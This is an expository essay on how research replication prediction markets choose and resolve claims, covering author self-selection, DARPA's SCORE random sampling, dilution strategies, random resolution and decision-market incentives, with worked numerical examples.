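Some authors learn of a problem only when someone else points it out. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine withdrew a paper on make-up and testosterone after a colleague who was using their open data to prepare a workshop questioned their statistical model. They would not have known to keep the claim off a market when they published it, because they still believed it.

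### The laboratories that nominated their own discoveries

In one project, researchers chose which of their own discoveries to replicate, and its authors and critics still disagree about the result. Four American university laboratories ran exploratory studies as usual, and each nominated four new findings. The nominating laboratory tested each finding on about 1,500 people. All four laboratories then replicated it with samples of the same size, whatever the initial test showed. Of the 16 initial tests, 13 gave a significant result. So did 55 of the 64 replications (86%), compared with about half in earlier projects.

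In *the reforms are working*, the Center for Open Science, whose director was one of the authors, credited the high rate to large samples, open materials and preregistration (filing an analysis plan before collecting the data). But selective nomination could also produce a high rate, because the laboratories nominated only some of the effects they had piloted, choosing ones that had looked real in the pilots.

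Jessica Hullman, who reviewed the article during the journal's later investigation, suggested in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024) that the effects might be special because the laboratories chose them knowing that replications would follow. She could find only a handful of the pilot preregistrations claimed in the article. Tal Yarkoni had already raised the missing detail about pilots when reviewing the original submission.

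The authors' reply was that their discoveries were not unusually obvious. They had asked 72 researchers to predict the findings from short descriptions, and 42% of the predictions were right. They had also asked 1,180 members of the public, who did no better on these findings than on findings from an earlier project with a low replication rate. Hullman was not convinced. For estimating *a*, they surveyed the wrong people, because outsiders had only a description to go on, whereas a laboratory has seen its own pilots. Private knowledge would produce findings that replicate well but are not unusually easy for outsiders to predict, though better methods would too.

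Other objections concerned the statistics. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024) pointed out that the project had not originally set out to study replicability and that its authors had not preregistered their analyses of it, although they claimed to have done so. In a first version of the critique, quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), they also objected that the comparison with earlier projects mixed different measures and sampling frames. One difference, described by Hullman (2023) in *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, is that the 86% includes laboratories' replications of their own findings.

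*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the article in September 2024. According to the *Retraction Note* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024), the editors upheld concerns including the missing preregistration and outcome measures chosen with knowledge of the data. All the authors agreed to the retraction because they had wrongly described the whole project as preregistered, but they disputed the other concerns. The editors invited them to submit a new manuscript.

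These results give only a rough estimate of a, and only under an assumption about how many piloted ideas were real. The authors remarked that their laboratories make risky predictions, most of which come to nothing. If fewer than half of the piloted ideas were real, 13 passes out of 16 imply signals that were right at least 81% of the time. But with only 16 findings, the underlying pass rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 95%. The laboratories also never replicated the pilots they held back, so there is no measured base rate to compare with the nominated findings. The case shows that laboratories with pilot data can assemble a list that replicates well, but not how much of that success came from choosing which findings to nominate.

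An organiser who needs a working figure might assume that a is between 0.6 and 0.75 for authors relying on their papers and memories. In a field with a base rate of 50%, that is a bias of 10 to 25 percentage points. The value of a should be higher where private pilots are cheap. This range is a judgement from indirect evidence, and a few dozen recorded author forecasts could overturn it.

### Why suspicion of silence can force authors to list

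Authors' knowledge matters less if withholding a claim counts against it, as silence counted against the companies in the previous section. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

In the evenly spread field of 1,000 claims, suppose that listing is free, that authors want readers to think well of their claims, and that an author who lists a claim also publishes the evidence, so traders price it at q. At first, readers infer nothing from an author's decision not to list, so they give every unlisted claim a 50% chance. Authors with claims above 0.5 gain by listing them. The 500 claims left average 0.25, and once readers realise this, authors with claims between 0.25 and 0.5 also gain by listing. The remaining 250 claims average 0.125, so authors list the next 125. After five rounds, only about 31 claims are unlisted, and the listed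 rate is 51.5%, close to the base rate of 50%. Economists call this process unravelling. Readers who foresee it will give unlisted claims a chance close to zero from the start.

The argument works only if the evidence is finely graded. If authors have only a good or a bad signal, as in the first calculation, unravelling stops after one round, because readers value an unlisted claim at its true worth, 1 − a, and the author gains nothing by listing it. The listed rate stays at a. A reader who knows a and can count the unlisted claims can still work out the base rate.

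Unravelling is harder still when the author's reward depends on the replication and not on the price. Let S be what silence costs the author in lost reputation. The listing threshold then falls to

t = (L + c − S) / (R + L)

With R = L = 1 and c = 0.2, as before, a penalty of 0.2 lowers the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 and the listed rate from 80% to 75%. A penalty of 0.6 lowers the listed rate to 65%. Authors would list every claim only if the penalty reached 1.2, which is more than they lose when a replication fails. Readers seem very unlikely to judge a missing market more harshly than a failed replication.

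### Where the argument breaks down

With a listing cost c, authors in this field list only claims with more than a 2c chance of replicating, as the previous section showed, so listed claims replicate at a rate of 0.5 + c. If writing a replication plan costs as much as a 10-point rise in the price is worth, the market overstates the field's replication rate by 10 points, even though every reader is fully suspicious.

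Readers may also be unsure whether the author has any evidence to reveal. Ronald Dye analysed this possibility in 1985, in work on why company managers keep information back. Suppose that authors list a claim by publishing a private follow-up study, that a share h of them have run one, and that the rest cannot prove that they haven't. A claim without a follow-up has a 50% chance of passing. Listing is free. Silence then covers both authors with nothing to show and authors with bad news, and readers value an unlisted claim at

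P = (√(1 − h) − (1 − h)) / h

Authors who have run a follow-up list the claims above P and hide the rest. If half of the authors have run one, P is 0.41. Authors then list 293 of the 1,000 claims, with a listed rate of 71%. Another 207 authors hide bad results, and traders can't tell them apart from the 500 who haven't run a follow-up. Even if 90% have run one, 216 authors hide bad results, although only 100 haven't run a follow-up. In that case P is 0.24 and the listed rate is 62%.

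Uncertainty about why authors leave claims off is probably a serious obstacle for research markets. An author may omit a claim because a pilot failed, but also because of a new job, a lack of interest in betting or a co-author's objection. Readers who can't tell these cases apart have to allow for the possibility that any omission has nothing to do with weak evidence.

Traders may be too trusting when authors leave a claim unlisted. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a simple laboratory game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence.

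Suppose such trust leads readers to value an unlisted claim halfway between the true average for unlisted claims and the 50% they would assume if leaving a claim unlisted revealed nothing about it. With free listing, authors in the evenly spread field then list the claims above 33%. Listed claims average 67%, and readers give unlisted claims a 33% chance when their true average is 17%.

Jin and colleagues found this excess of trust when players did not receive repeated feedback. Such feedback is hard to provide on a research market, because traders see how listed claims turn out but can't learn how often unlisted claims fail to replicate unless someone tests those too. Years of experience may therefore not make traders more suspicious. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure recommends that policymakers help customers interpret non-disclosure. An organiser could do the same for traders, but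 would need replication results for some unlisted claims.

### Hanson's argument that authors will bet

Hanson uses similar reasoning to answer Harry Crane, who prefers author bets to open markets partly because traders know less about a paper than its authors do. *Bets As Signals of Article Quality* argues that authors will trade too, so prices will include what they know. Hanson expects traders to anticipate this and hold the price down, so that an author who stays out looks bad. The most confident authors therefore buy, which makes abstaining look worse for everyone else.

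Traders need to know whether the author has bought. Hanson suggests that a market could flag authors' offers, which would solve that problem but would not tell traders why an author stayed out. Hanson points out that observers of an author's bet have trouble allowing for the author's wealth and dislike of risk, and the same trouble arises when there is no bet. If neither bets, traders can't distinguish a doctoral student with no money to spare from a professor with private doubts. This is Dye's problem again, and it lets doubtful authors stay out without revealing their doubts.

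More importantly, Hanson is describing open markets, where anyone can offer a bet on a paper and sceptics can visibly push the price down if the author doesn't bet. When authors control listing, an author with a weak claim can avoid this by never opening a market. Expecting authors to bet could even make selection worse, because listing costs more if they have to buy contracts to defend each listed claim. With R = L = 1, raising c from 0.2 to 0.4 lifts the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 and the listed rate from 80% to 85%.

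### Claims that nobody knows are missing

All of this reasoning depends on readers noticing what an author has left out. In the example of the author who listed four findings out of ten, a reader who knows about all ten can ask why six are missing and mark those six down. Someone who knows only about the four can't do this, and may think the author lists everything. The author's reputation then doesn't suffer, so S is zero for the missing six.

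Even when a paper is published, readers need some effort to notice that an author listed its second finding instead of its first. In the dispute over the four laboratories, outsiders could examine 16 nominated discoveries but not all the pilots behind them.

Readers' suspicion of silence therefore affects only the claims they know about. Suppose readers know about half of the 1,000 claims in the evenly spread field, and an author loses 0.6 by not listing one of those. Authors then list 350 of the claims readers know about, with a threshold of 0.3, and 200 of the others, with the usual threshold of 0.6. The listed rate is 70%, compared with 65% if readers had known about every claim. A complete register of claims would let readers notice more of the omissions.

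## Drawing claims at random from the published literature

A register of claims lets readers notice what an author has left out, but the author still decides what to list. An organiser can avoid this by drawing claims at random from published papers. If an organiser drew 400 claims this way from the evenly spread field, about half would pass, compared with 80% of the 400 that authors chose to list. Chance would rarely move the random sample's pass rate by more than 5 percentage points.

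DARPA's SCORE programme (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) is the largest project to draw claims this way. It began in 2019 and published its main results in April 2026.

### What SCORE was for

The US Department of Defense uses social and behavioural research to plan operations, as *Replication Markets* (2020) explains, so it has an interest in knowing which findings to trust. Replicating thousands of them would cost too much. *Systematizing confidence in open research and evidence (SCORE)* (Alipourfard, Arendt and colleagues, 2021) describes the department's programme to develop algorithms that could score claims quickly and in large numbers. Human forecasters also scored claims, and replications showed how accurate the scores were.

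The Center for Open Science sampled the claims and coordinated the replications, and separate teams made the forecasts. Replication Markets ran surveys and prediction markets, repliCATS had small groups discuss each claim before giving a probability, and three more teams built automated forecasters. Neither the authors nor the forecasters had a say in which claims were listed, although the arrangement wasn't designed to stop authors from selecting them.

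### From a list of journals to a worded claim

The organiser starts by defining the sampling frame. Center for Open Science's *The SCORE Project* (2019) describes a planned database of about 30,000 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in more than 60 journals. The Center wanted to cover the main subdisciplines of each field, and gave priority to large journals with many citations per article. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers settled on 62 journals through informal review and nominations. The organisers' preferences could still affect which journals were included, but they did not choose individual papers. Under this method, authors can no longer keep a paper off the market by not submitting it.

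The next step is to stratify the frame by dividing it into groups and drawing a set number of papers from each. The SCORE team aimed for five papers per journal per year, or about 50 per journal over the decade. This prevents one journal or year from dominating the sample by chance. It also limits the share of the sample that can come from an author who publishes many papers in one journal in a short time.

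Drawing the same number of papers from each journal gives papers in small journals a better chance of selection. Suppose one journal publishes 300 eligible papers a year, of which 40% would replicate, and another publishes 30, of which 70% would. A random draw of five papers from each has an expected replication rate of 55%, although only 43% of the 330 papers would replicate. To estimate the rate for all eligible papers, an organiser has to weight each journal's result by the number of eligible papers it published.

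Within each group, a random number generator picks the papers. The SCORE team replaced ineligible papers with others from the same journal and year until it had five or ran out. Authors should have no veto over the claims drawn. If authors in the evenly spread field vetoed half of the claims with less than a 0.3 chance of passing, the remaining 850 would pass at a rate of 56%, a 6-point bias despite the random draw. SCORE's replicators asked authors for their original materials and invited them to review the replication plans, so authors could object to a poor test but could not withdraw the claim.

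Someone other than the author then extracts the claim and words it. In SCORE, a trained coder read each paper and looked for a statistically significant result that supported a claim in the abstract. For most papers, the coder extracted only one. This prevents the author from listing only the best of several findings, or choosing a narrow wording or an easy definition of success. When an abstract contains several eligible claims, coders need a fixed rule for choosing among them, or they could favour the ones they find convincing.

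The last step is to publish the draw so that outsiders can check it. Otherwise, an organiser could draw several samples and keep the one that looked best, perhaps under pressure from authors. In the evenly spread field, an organiser who knew every private probability and kept the best of five 20-claim samples would get claims whose probabilities averaged about 58%.

To rule this out, the organiser can post the full sampling frame and code, then name a future public lottery whose numbers will seed the random number generator. Anyone can then repeat the draw and get the same papers. The Center for Open Science's *SCORE* points readers to an account of how coders extracted the claims, the programme's data and code, and a registry with entries for hundreds of individual studies.

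### Why the totals range from 3,000 to 4,000

Accounts of SCORE give different totals because it had two phases. In the first, which ended in November 2020, coders extracted one claim from each of 3,000 papers. The second added 900 claims, and forecasters judged 200 papers as a whole (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023, *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*). The papers from both phases make up the stratified random sample of 3,900.

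Replication Markets traded on the first-phase claims, about 300 a month. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares the forecasts of Replication Markets and repliCATS, so it gives their corpus as 3,000 papers.

The *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset contains 4,000 claims. The 100 beyond the 3,900 single claims are probably those that repliCATS judged in a side project on COVID-19 preprints (papers posted online before peer review). *Next Steps for the SCORE Project* (Errington and Tyner, 2022) gives a larger figure of 7,066 extracted claims, which equals the 3,900 single claims, the 100 from preprints and 3,066 more from the 200 papers in which coders extracted every main claim.

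### The base rate in SCORE

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. The replications found a significant result in the original direction for 151 claims (55.1%). The rate is 49.3% if every paper counts equally, so that a paper with three of its four tested claims replicated counts as 0.75 of a success. These are good estimates of the base rate for such claims, although feasibility influenced which of the sampled claims the teams replicated.

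The rate by claim is higher because papers with more tested claims tended to have higher rates. For a market that lists one claim per paper, the right comparison is the rate by paper, 49.3% (95% confidence interval 43.8% to 54.7%).

Most of the replications were large. The typical one had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original study had reported. But the replications usually found much smaller effects, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. For 24 of the claims, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

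The replication rate also depends heavily on how success is measured. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest figure comes from pooling the original data with the new data, so it isn't an independent test. The lowest comes from requiring the original effect to lie within the replication's confidence interval, so a replication that finds a much larger effect counts as a failure. An organiser who compares a market with SCORE therefore has to use the same measure for both.

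Before anyone traded on individual claims, the Replication Markets team asked forecasters to predict the overall replication rate. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) reports that 226 people guessed 49% on average. This was almost exactly right, whereas traders in earlier markets had been too optimistic about individual findings.

The same forecasters were less accurate about individual fields. They expected economics to have the highest replication rate, at 58%, and psychology and education the lowest, at 42%. In the replications, economics had the lowest rate, at 42.5%, and education the highest, at 63.1%. These differences could easily be chance, since only 13 of the papers were in education. A draw large enough to estimate an overall rate may be far too small to compare the fields within it, so an organiser should not use these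 results to rank fields.

### Selection that happens before publication

Drawing claims at random from journals prevents authors from choosing which published claims to list, but it still excludes claims that authors and editors did not publish. SCORE also accepted only positive results, so its figures do not cover qualitative research or claims that an effect is absent.

In the 200 papers from which coders extracted every main claim, 2,747 of the 3,066 claims (89.6%) were statistically significant. The share is probably this high because many non-significant results never reached a journal, or because authors reworked their analyses until the results became significant. If researchers had published everything they tested, nearly all of their hypotheses would have to be true and nearly all of their studies large enough to show it. That is unlikely, since only about half of the positive claims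 replicated.

The 89.6% may be somewhat too high for the literature as a whole. Miske and colleagues explain that the Center chose the 200 papers partly because it expected to be able to replicate them, and that every paper had at least one significant result in its abstract. Leaving out one significant claim per paper lowers the share only to 88.9%. But papers with no significant results were never eligible, and their number can't be estimated from this sample.

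Selection before publication can make published claims unrepresentative of the hypotheses researchers test. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect. They get 80 true positives and 45 false positives. If they publish all 125 and only 14 of the 875 non-significant results, about 90% of published results are significant. About 64% of claims drawn at random from the significant results would be true, compared with 10% of all the hypotheses tested. Drawing more papers cannot correct for this difference, which statistical corrections for publication bias try to address.

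### Prominent journals and old papers

The frame also excludes most journals. SCORE's were relatively prominent, and Tyner and colleagues note that less prominent ones might have higher or lower replication rates. The COVID-19 side project gives organisers some reason not to assume the rates are lower. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) replicated claims from papers that had not yet been through peer review. Of the 29 replications with adequate statistical power, 19 (66%) succeeded, compared with 49.3% in SCORE. With so few replications, the difference could be chance, and research on a pandemic is unusual in other ways.

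A major advantage of old papers is that their authors could not prepare for the draw, because they did not know it would happen. This also means that a market on those papers gives authors no incentive to do better work now. The results may also be out of date. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) points out that reforms over the past decade might have made newer research more reliable than the papers in SCORE.

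Older claims can also be harder to test. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A replicator today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. These are different tests, so traders need to know which one the replicator will run.

An organiser who wants to influence current research could announce that the market will draw claims from each future year's papers. This would give authors a reason to make their claims sturdier, but it would also give them time to change which claims enter the pool.

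### Withholding claims from future papers

The most direct response would be not to publish a risky claim at all. This costs an author much more than not listing it. Suppose that publishing a claim is worth B to its author, and that there is a probability d that the organiser draws the claim and tests it. As before, a pass earns R and a failure costs L. The organiser pays for the listing. The author gains by publishing if

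B + d[qR − (1 − q)L] ≥ 0

which gives a threshold for publication of

(L − B/d) / (R + L)

The SCORE team drew about 13% of the papers in its sampling frame. Even if it had tested every paper it drew, an author with R = L = 1 would publish everything if a publication was worth at least 0.13, or about an eighth of the loss from a failed replication. Few researchers would give up a paper to avoid a risk of this size.

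But an author may lose nothing by leaving a secondary finding out of a paper, so B is close to zero and the threshold is 0.5, the same as when an author can list claims for free. Authors who expect a draw could therefore publish as many papers as before but leave out the findings they trust least. They could also keep a doubtful finding in the paper but out of the abstract, where SCORE's coders would not have looked for it. Drawing from every claim in the paper prevents authors from avoiding the draw this way, but it doesn't stop them from leaving findings out of the paper altogether.

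### Flooding the frame with safe claims

Authors can also dilute their risky claims with safe ones. Suppose an author has two risky claims, each with a 30% chance of passing, and the organiser will draw one of the author's claims at random. If the author adds eight safe claims, each with a 95% chance of passing, the probability of drawing a risky claim falls from 100% to 20%, and the chance that the drawn claim passes rises from 30% to 82%.

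The sample is still fair, because the author's ten claims have an average pass rate of 82%. But the two claims readers probably care about are no more reliable than before, and the organiser is now unlikely to test either.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much work it takes to add safe claims. With R = L = 1, the author expects to lose 0.4 from a test of a risky claim and to gain 0.9 from a test of a safe one. Adding the eight safe claims raises the expected result from −0.4 to 0.64, a gain of 0.13 per added claim. If a failed replication were only mildly embarrassing, that gain would be too small to justify running a new study. Adding a few obvious results to a paper the author is already writing would take much less work.

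The incentive to add safe claims also depends on how the organiser sets the number of draws. If the number of places is limited, safe claims compete for them and make each risky claim less likely to be drawn. If every claim in the frame instead has a fixed 13% chance, adding safe claims doesn't protect the risky ones. The author may still want the extra passes, and these raise the field's pass rate.

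### Drawing by claim, by paper or by author

How much safe claims can dilute the sample depends on whether the organiser draws claims, papers or authors. Suppose a field has 100 authors, each with two papers that make one risky claim each, and 30% of all these claims would pass. Ten of the authors then add eight safe claims each. The table gives the expected pass rate for each sampling unit when the organiser draws units with equal chances and, if the units are papers or authors, picks one claim at random from each one drawn.

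| Organiser draws by | Safe claims go into existing papers | Safe claims go into new papers |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 49% | 49% |
| Paper | 35% | 49% |
| Author | 35% | 35% |

When the organiser draws by claim, a tenth of the authors can raise the whole field's rate by 19 points. Drawing by claim also gives a lot of influence to papers with many claims. Among the papers that Miske and colleagues reanalysed, the number of claims assessed per paper ranged from 1 to 37, so a paper with 37 claims would count 37 times as much as a paper with one.

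Claims from the same paper also tend to pass or fail together, so they give less information than the same number from different papers. If the organiser tests m claims from each paper and their results have a correlation of ρ, then n claims are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Four claims from each of 50 papers, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 80 claims from separate papers and not 200.

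Drawing by claim would also take a lot of work, because it requires a complete list of claims. The 200 papers in SCORE had about 15 claims each, so a list for 30,000 papers would have about 460,000. An organiser who needs the rate by claim can instead draw papers at random, extract every claim from those papers only, and test one random claim from each. The organiser must then weight each result by the number of claims in its paper.

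Drawing by paper, as SCORE did, takes less work and matches how journals and readers usually think about research. Adding extra results to a paper can dilute the sample only if the coder picks a claim from that paper at random. If the coder always takes the most central claim in the abstract, the extra results make no difference, and the 35% in the middle row goes back to 30%. Authors can still publish safe findings as separate papers, but each one has to pass peer review.

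Drawing by author limits the bias in both columns, since an author gets one place however many papers they write. But it also gives a single author the most to gain from dilution, because each safe claim they add lowers the chance that one of their risky claims fills that place. If all 100 authors added safe claims in the same way, the rate would be 82% whichever unit the organiser used.

Most papers also have several authors, so an organiser has to decide whom a claim belongs to. If it belongs to every author, papers with long author lists are more likely to be drawn. If it belongs to one named author, teams may choose that person strategically. The result describes the average author, so someone with one paper counts as much as someone with fifty.

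For most markets, the best choice is probably to draw papers at random and take the most central claim from each. An organiser who worries about prolific authors could also limit the number of papers per author and weight the results to allow for the limit. Taking only central claims leaves secondary findings untested, so an organiser who wants to know about those needs a separate draw, with a separate rate.

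### Giving important claims a better chance

A purely random draw gives a finding that guides medical treatment the same chance of selection as one that nobody will ever use. Marcoci and colleagues argue that replication is probably most worthwhile when a finding is uncertain and could affect research, policy or practice. An organiser can follow this advice and still estimate the base rate by giving important claims a higher, known chance of selection and then correcting the estimate for it.

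Suppose a field has 200 influential claims, 65% of which would pass, and 800 others, 45% of which would pass, so the base rate is 49%. If the organiser draws 100 from each group, the raw pass rate should be about 55%. Weighting the groups by their true sizes brings it back to 49%. The weighted estimate is somewhat less precise than one from a plain random sample of 200 claims, with a standard error of 4.1 percentage points rather than 3.5.

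Weighting also makes dilution harder. If each of the two risky claims in the earlier example had ten times the chance of each safe one, a single draw would pick a risky claim 71% of the time instead of 20%. But weighting works only if authors cannot influence the weights. Citation counts are convenient weights, but authors can raise them by promoting the papers they trust, and new papers have few citations. Weights from readers or funders who have no stake in the result are safer, and the organiser should set them before the draw.

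### The cost in traders' time

The main drawback of a random draw is that traders have to spend time on claims nobody asked about. An author or reader who proposes a claim wants the answer, but many published findings have nobody who does, and a forecast for one of them may never influence a decision.

Fraser and colleagues report that workshop groups took just under 30 minutes per claim on average, and they name participant fatigue as a drawback of relying on human forecasts. At that pace, groups of five would need about 7,500 person-hours for 3,000 claims, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person. A market spreads the work more unevenly. Replication Markets listed about 300 claims in each monthly round, so a trader who gave ten minutes to every claim would have needed 50 hours a month. Most traders would surely skip some, and the prices of obscure claims would reflect little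 thought.

The organiser would also have to set aside about $208,000 to cover the automated market maker's possible losses on 3,000 claims with b at 100. A smaller b would reduce this sum, but also the reward for studying each claim.

An organiser can cut costs by drawing only a few hundred claims, which is enough for a useful overall pass rate. Readers could request forecasts for other claims on a separate list. The organiser should publish the pass rates for the two lists separately because the claims readers request, like those authors choose, are not a random sample.

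## Resolving a random subset of claims

Most organisers cannot afford to replicate even a few hundred claims. Under random resolution, they instead replicate a randomly chosen part of the list, and each claim has a known chance r of being tested. In the comments under Anna Dreber's call for traders, *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019), a team member said a full replication cost about $10,000 and a forecast about $660. At those prices, forecasting 3,000 claims and replicating 200 of them costs about $4 million, while replicating all 3,000 would cost $30 million.

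Traders cannot tell which claims the draw will pick, so they have a reason to price all of them carefully. Suppose the organiser will replicate 20 of 200 listed claims and refund the bets on the rest. A trader who pays 0.60 per share for a claim with a 0.75 chance of replicating now expects to make 0.015 per share, a tenth of the 0.15 expected if the claim were certain to be tested. The expected profit stays positive until the price reaches 0.75.

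The smaller reward does matter, because a trader who could have expected $5 for reading a paper closely now expects 50 cents. The organiser can restore the original expected reward by dividing all gains and losses by r, which here means multiplying them by 10.

### Hanson's audit lottery

In 1990, Hanson described a similar scheme for bets that are too small to pay for a verdict. John and Mary each put up $5 on whether it will rain on Monday. The rules allow a judging fee of at most 10% of the stakes, or $1, but the judge charges $5. The whole $10 therefore goes into a gamble with a one-in-five chance of returning $50. If the gamble succeeds, the judge gets $5, which is now 10% of the pot, and the winner of the bet gets $45. If it fails, the $10 is lost and nobody needs a judge.

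On average, the lottery costs the bettors nothing. Suppose rain has a 60% chance and John has bet on it. With a judge who charged only $1, John would have a 60% chance of $9, which is worth $5.40. With the lottery, he has a 12% chance of $45, which is worth the same. Bettors who dislike the extra risk can offset it by betting that the pot will vanish. At fair odds, John could pay $4 for a side bet that returns $5 if it does.

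If M is the money at stake, f the maximum fee and J the judge's price, the chance of a verdict is

r = fM / J

up to a limit of 1. For a $10,000 replication and a 10% fee, a claim with $1,000 at stake has a 1% chance of a test, and one with $20,000 at stake has a 20% chance. Claims that attract a lot of money are therefore more likely to face a test, and they may not be typical of the list. To estimate the listed rate, the organiser would have to weight each result by 1/r. The stakes may also shrink before the judging date, because Hanson expected the fee to encourage traders to sell early and "settle out of court".

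### When prices influence which claims face a test

Dreber and colleagues suggested using market prices to choose which claims to replicate. A market whose prices help to choose an action is called a decision market, and it can give traders a reason to bet against their own beliefs.

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who will hire whichever of two developers seems more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. Correcting only A's price earns the expert nothing, because the manager still hires B and the bets on A are void. If the expert also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert profits from having corrected A's price.

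The same trick works with replications. Suppose an organiser will test whichever of two claims has the lower price and refund the bets on the other. The last trader to act sees claim A at 0.40 and claim B at 0.30, agrees with B's price, but gives A a 0.70 chance. Raising only A to 0.70 would earn nothing, because the organiser would test B and refund the bets on A. If the trader also raises B to 0.75, which is 45 points above the trader's own estimate, the organiser will test A. With b at 100, the trader then expects to make about $18 on A and gets a refund on B.

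An author could protect a weak claim in the same way. If the organiser tests only the lowest-priced claims, the author can buy contracts on it until its price is high enough to avoid a test, and then collect the refund.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives a short proof that a decision market can always reward honest bets only if every claim has some chance of being tested, whatever the final prices are. Suppose that, at some set of final prices, the organiser would never test claim A. Take two traders who disagree about A but agree about everything else. No result can show which of them is right about A, so any given bet has the same expected payoff for both. The same bet is therefore best for both, although their honest bets would differ.

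The organiser must also divide the payoffs on each claim by its chance of a test. Suppose a trader's bet on claim i would earn sᵢ on average if the organiser tested that claim, and the chance of a test is rᵢ. Over all claims, the expected payoff is then

Σ rᵢ × (sᵢ / rᵢ) = Σ sᵢ

The weighting cancels out each claim's chance of being tested, so the trader expects the same payoff as if the organiser tested every claim and gains nothing by changing which ones are tested. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each student's exam. Students will neglect questions that are seldom graded, unless the assistant might grade any question and gives more weight to those less likely to be graded.

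If the organiser sets in advance each claim's chance of being resolved, and prices cannot change it, traders do best by betting honestly even without this scaling. That is why simple refunds worked in the market with 200 claims.

The proof covers traders who consider only the expected payoff of their current trade. Chen and colleagues leave out anything a trader might gain or lose outside the market, which is a serious limitation when the trader is an author. An author worried about a promotion may be willing to lose $50 to keep a weak claim from being tested.

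### The cost in risk

An organiser can divide payoffs by r in two ways. One is to refund bets on untested claims and multiply both gains and losses on tested claims by 1/r. The other is to give no refunds but pay 1/r for each winning contract. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) proposes this second method. Hanson's lottery does the same thing, since a successful gamble makes every contract worth five times as much.

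The table shows what happens to our trader, who buys one contract at 0.60 on a claim with a 0.75 chance of passing. In the last two rows, r is 0.1.

| Payment rule | Possible profits | Largest loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser tests every claim | 0.40 or −0.60 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Refunds, with gains and losses multiplied by 10 | 4.00, 0 or −6.00 | 6.00 | 1.44 |
| No refunds, winning contract pays 10 | 9.40 or −0.60 | 0.60 | 2.63 |

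The expected profit is 0.15 in every row, but the risk differs greatly. With refunds, the trader can lose ten times the price of the contract, so the organiser must ask for a large deposit. Without refunds, the trader can lose only the price of the contract, but has a 92.5% chance of doing so. Many people would turn down that bet even if they were sure the price was wrong.

The organiser takes on more risk too. Under the refund rule, the most the automated market maker can lose on a tested claim that opens at 0.50 rises from $69 to $693. If the organiser tests exactly 20 of the 200 claims, the total cap is still about $13,900, the same as for testing all of them, because a tenth as many claims can lose ten times as much each. But if chances vary between claims, one with a 1% chance of a test could cost about $6,900, and Chen and colleagues show that the possible loss grows without limit as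 the chance approaches zero. An organiser who can afford to lose at most $5,000 on a claim must therefore give it at least a 1.4% chance.

Contracts that pay 1/r put no fixed limit on the possible loss, because traders can keep buying. Someone who spends $100 on a claim that opens at 0.50 gets about 149 contracts. If the claim passes, they pay $149 under full resolution but $1,490 when r is 0.1.

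Wang and Pfeiffer suggest passing this risk to insurers, who would bet on whether the organiser tests a claim but not on whether it passes. A complete pair of contracts is such a bet, since it costs 1 and pays 1/r if the organiser tests the claim, whatever the result. Insurers who sell these pairs take on risk from the organiser, much as the side bets in Hanson's lottery transfer risk away from the bettors.

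### A decision market on 41 online experiments

*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic test of a decision market for choosing replications. The team looked for social science experiments published in the journal *PNAS* between 2015 and 2018 that used participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They found 44 papers that met their criteria and dropped three because the software no longer existed or the methods were unfamiliar to them. They took one significant result from each of the other papers and registered a replication plan for all 41 before collecting any forecasts.

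The 162 traders, all with a PhD or studying for one, each received 100 tokens worth $50 and traded for two weeks. They knew that the team would replicate the 12 claims with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the 17 in between. A winning contract paid one token if the claim was in the top or bottom group and 8.5 tokens (17/2) if it was one of the two random claims. Contracts on the 15 untested claims paid nothing.

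| Final price | Claims | Average price | Replications | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 12 | 12 | 0.87 | 12 | 10 (83%) |
| Middle | 17 | 0.57 | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom 12 | 12 | 0.30 | 12 | 4 (33%) |
| All | 41 | 0.58 | 26 | 14 (54%) |

Prices in the top and bottom groups were close to the actual pass rates. Holzmeister and colleagues call the gap between the two groups suggestive, since each had only 12 claims. Forecasts from an unpaid survey taken before trading correlated with outcomes almost as well as market prices did (0.48 versus 0.51). Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that a simple poll could be a cheaper way to choose which claims to replicate. The study cannot show whether the random draws and larger payoffs made traders more honest, because there was no comparison market without them.

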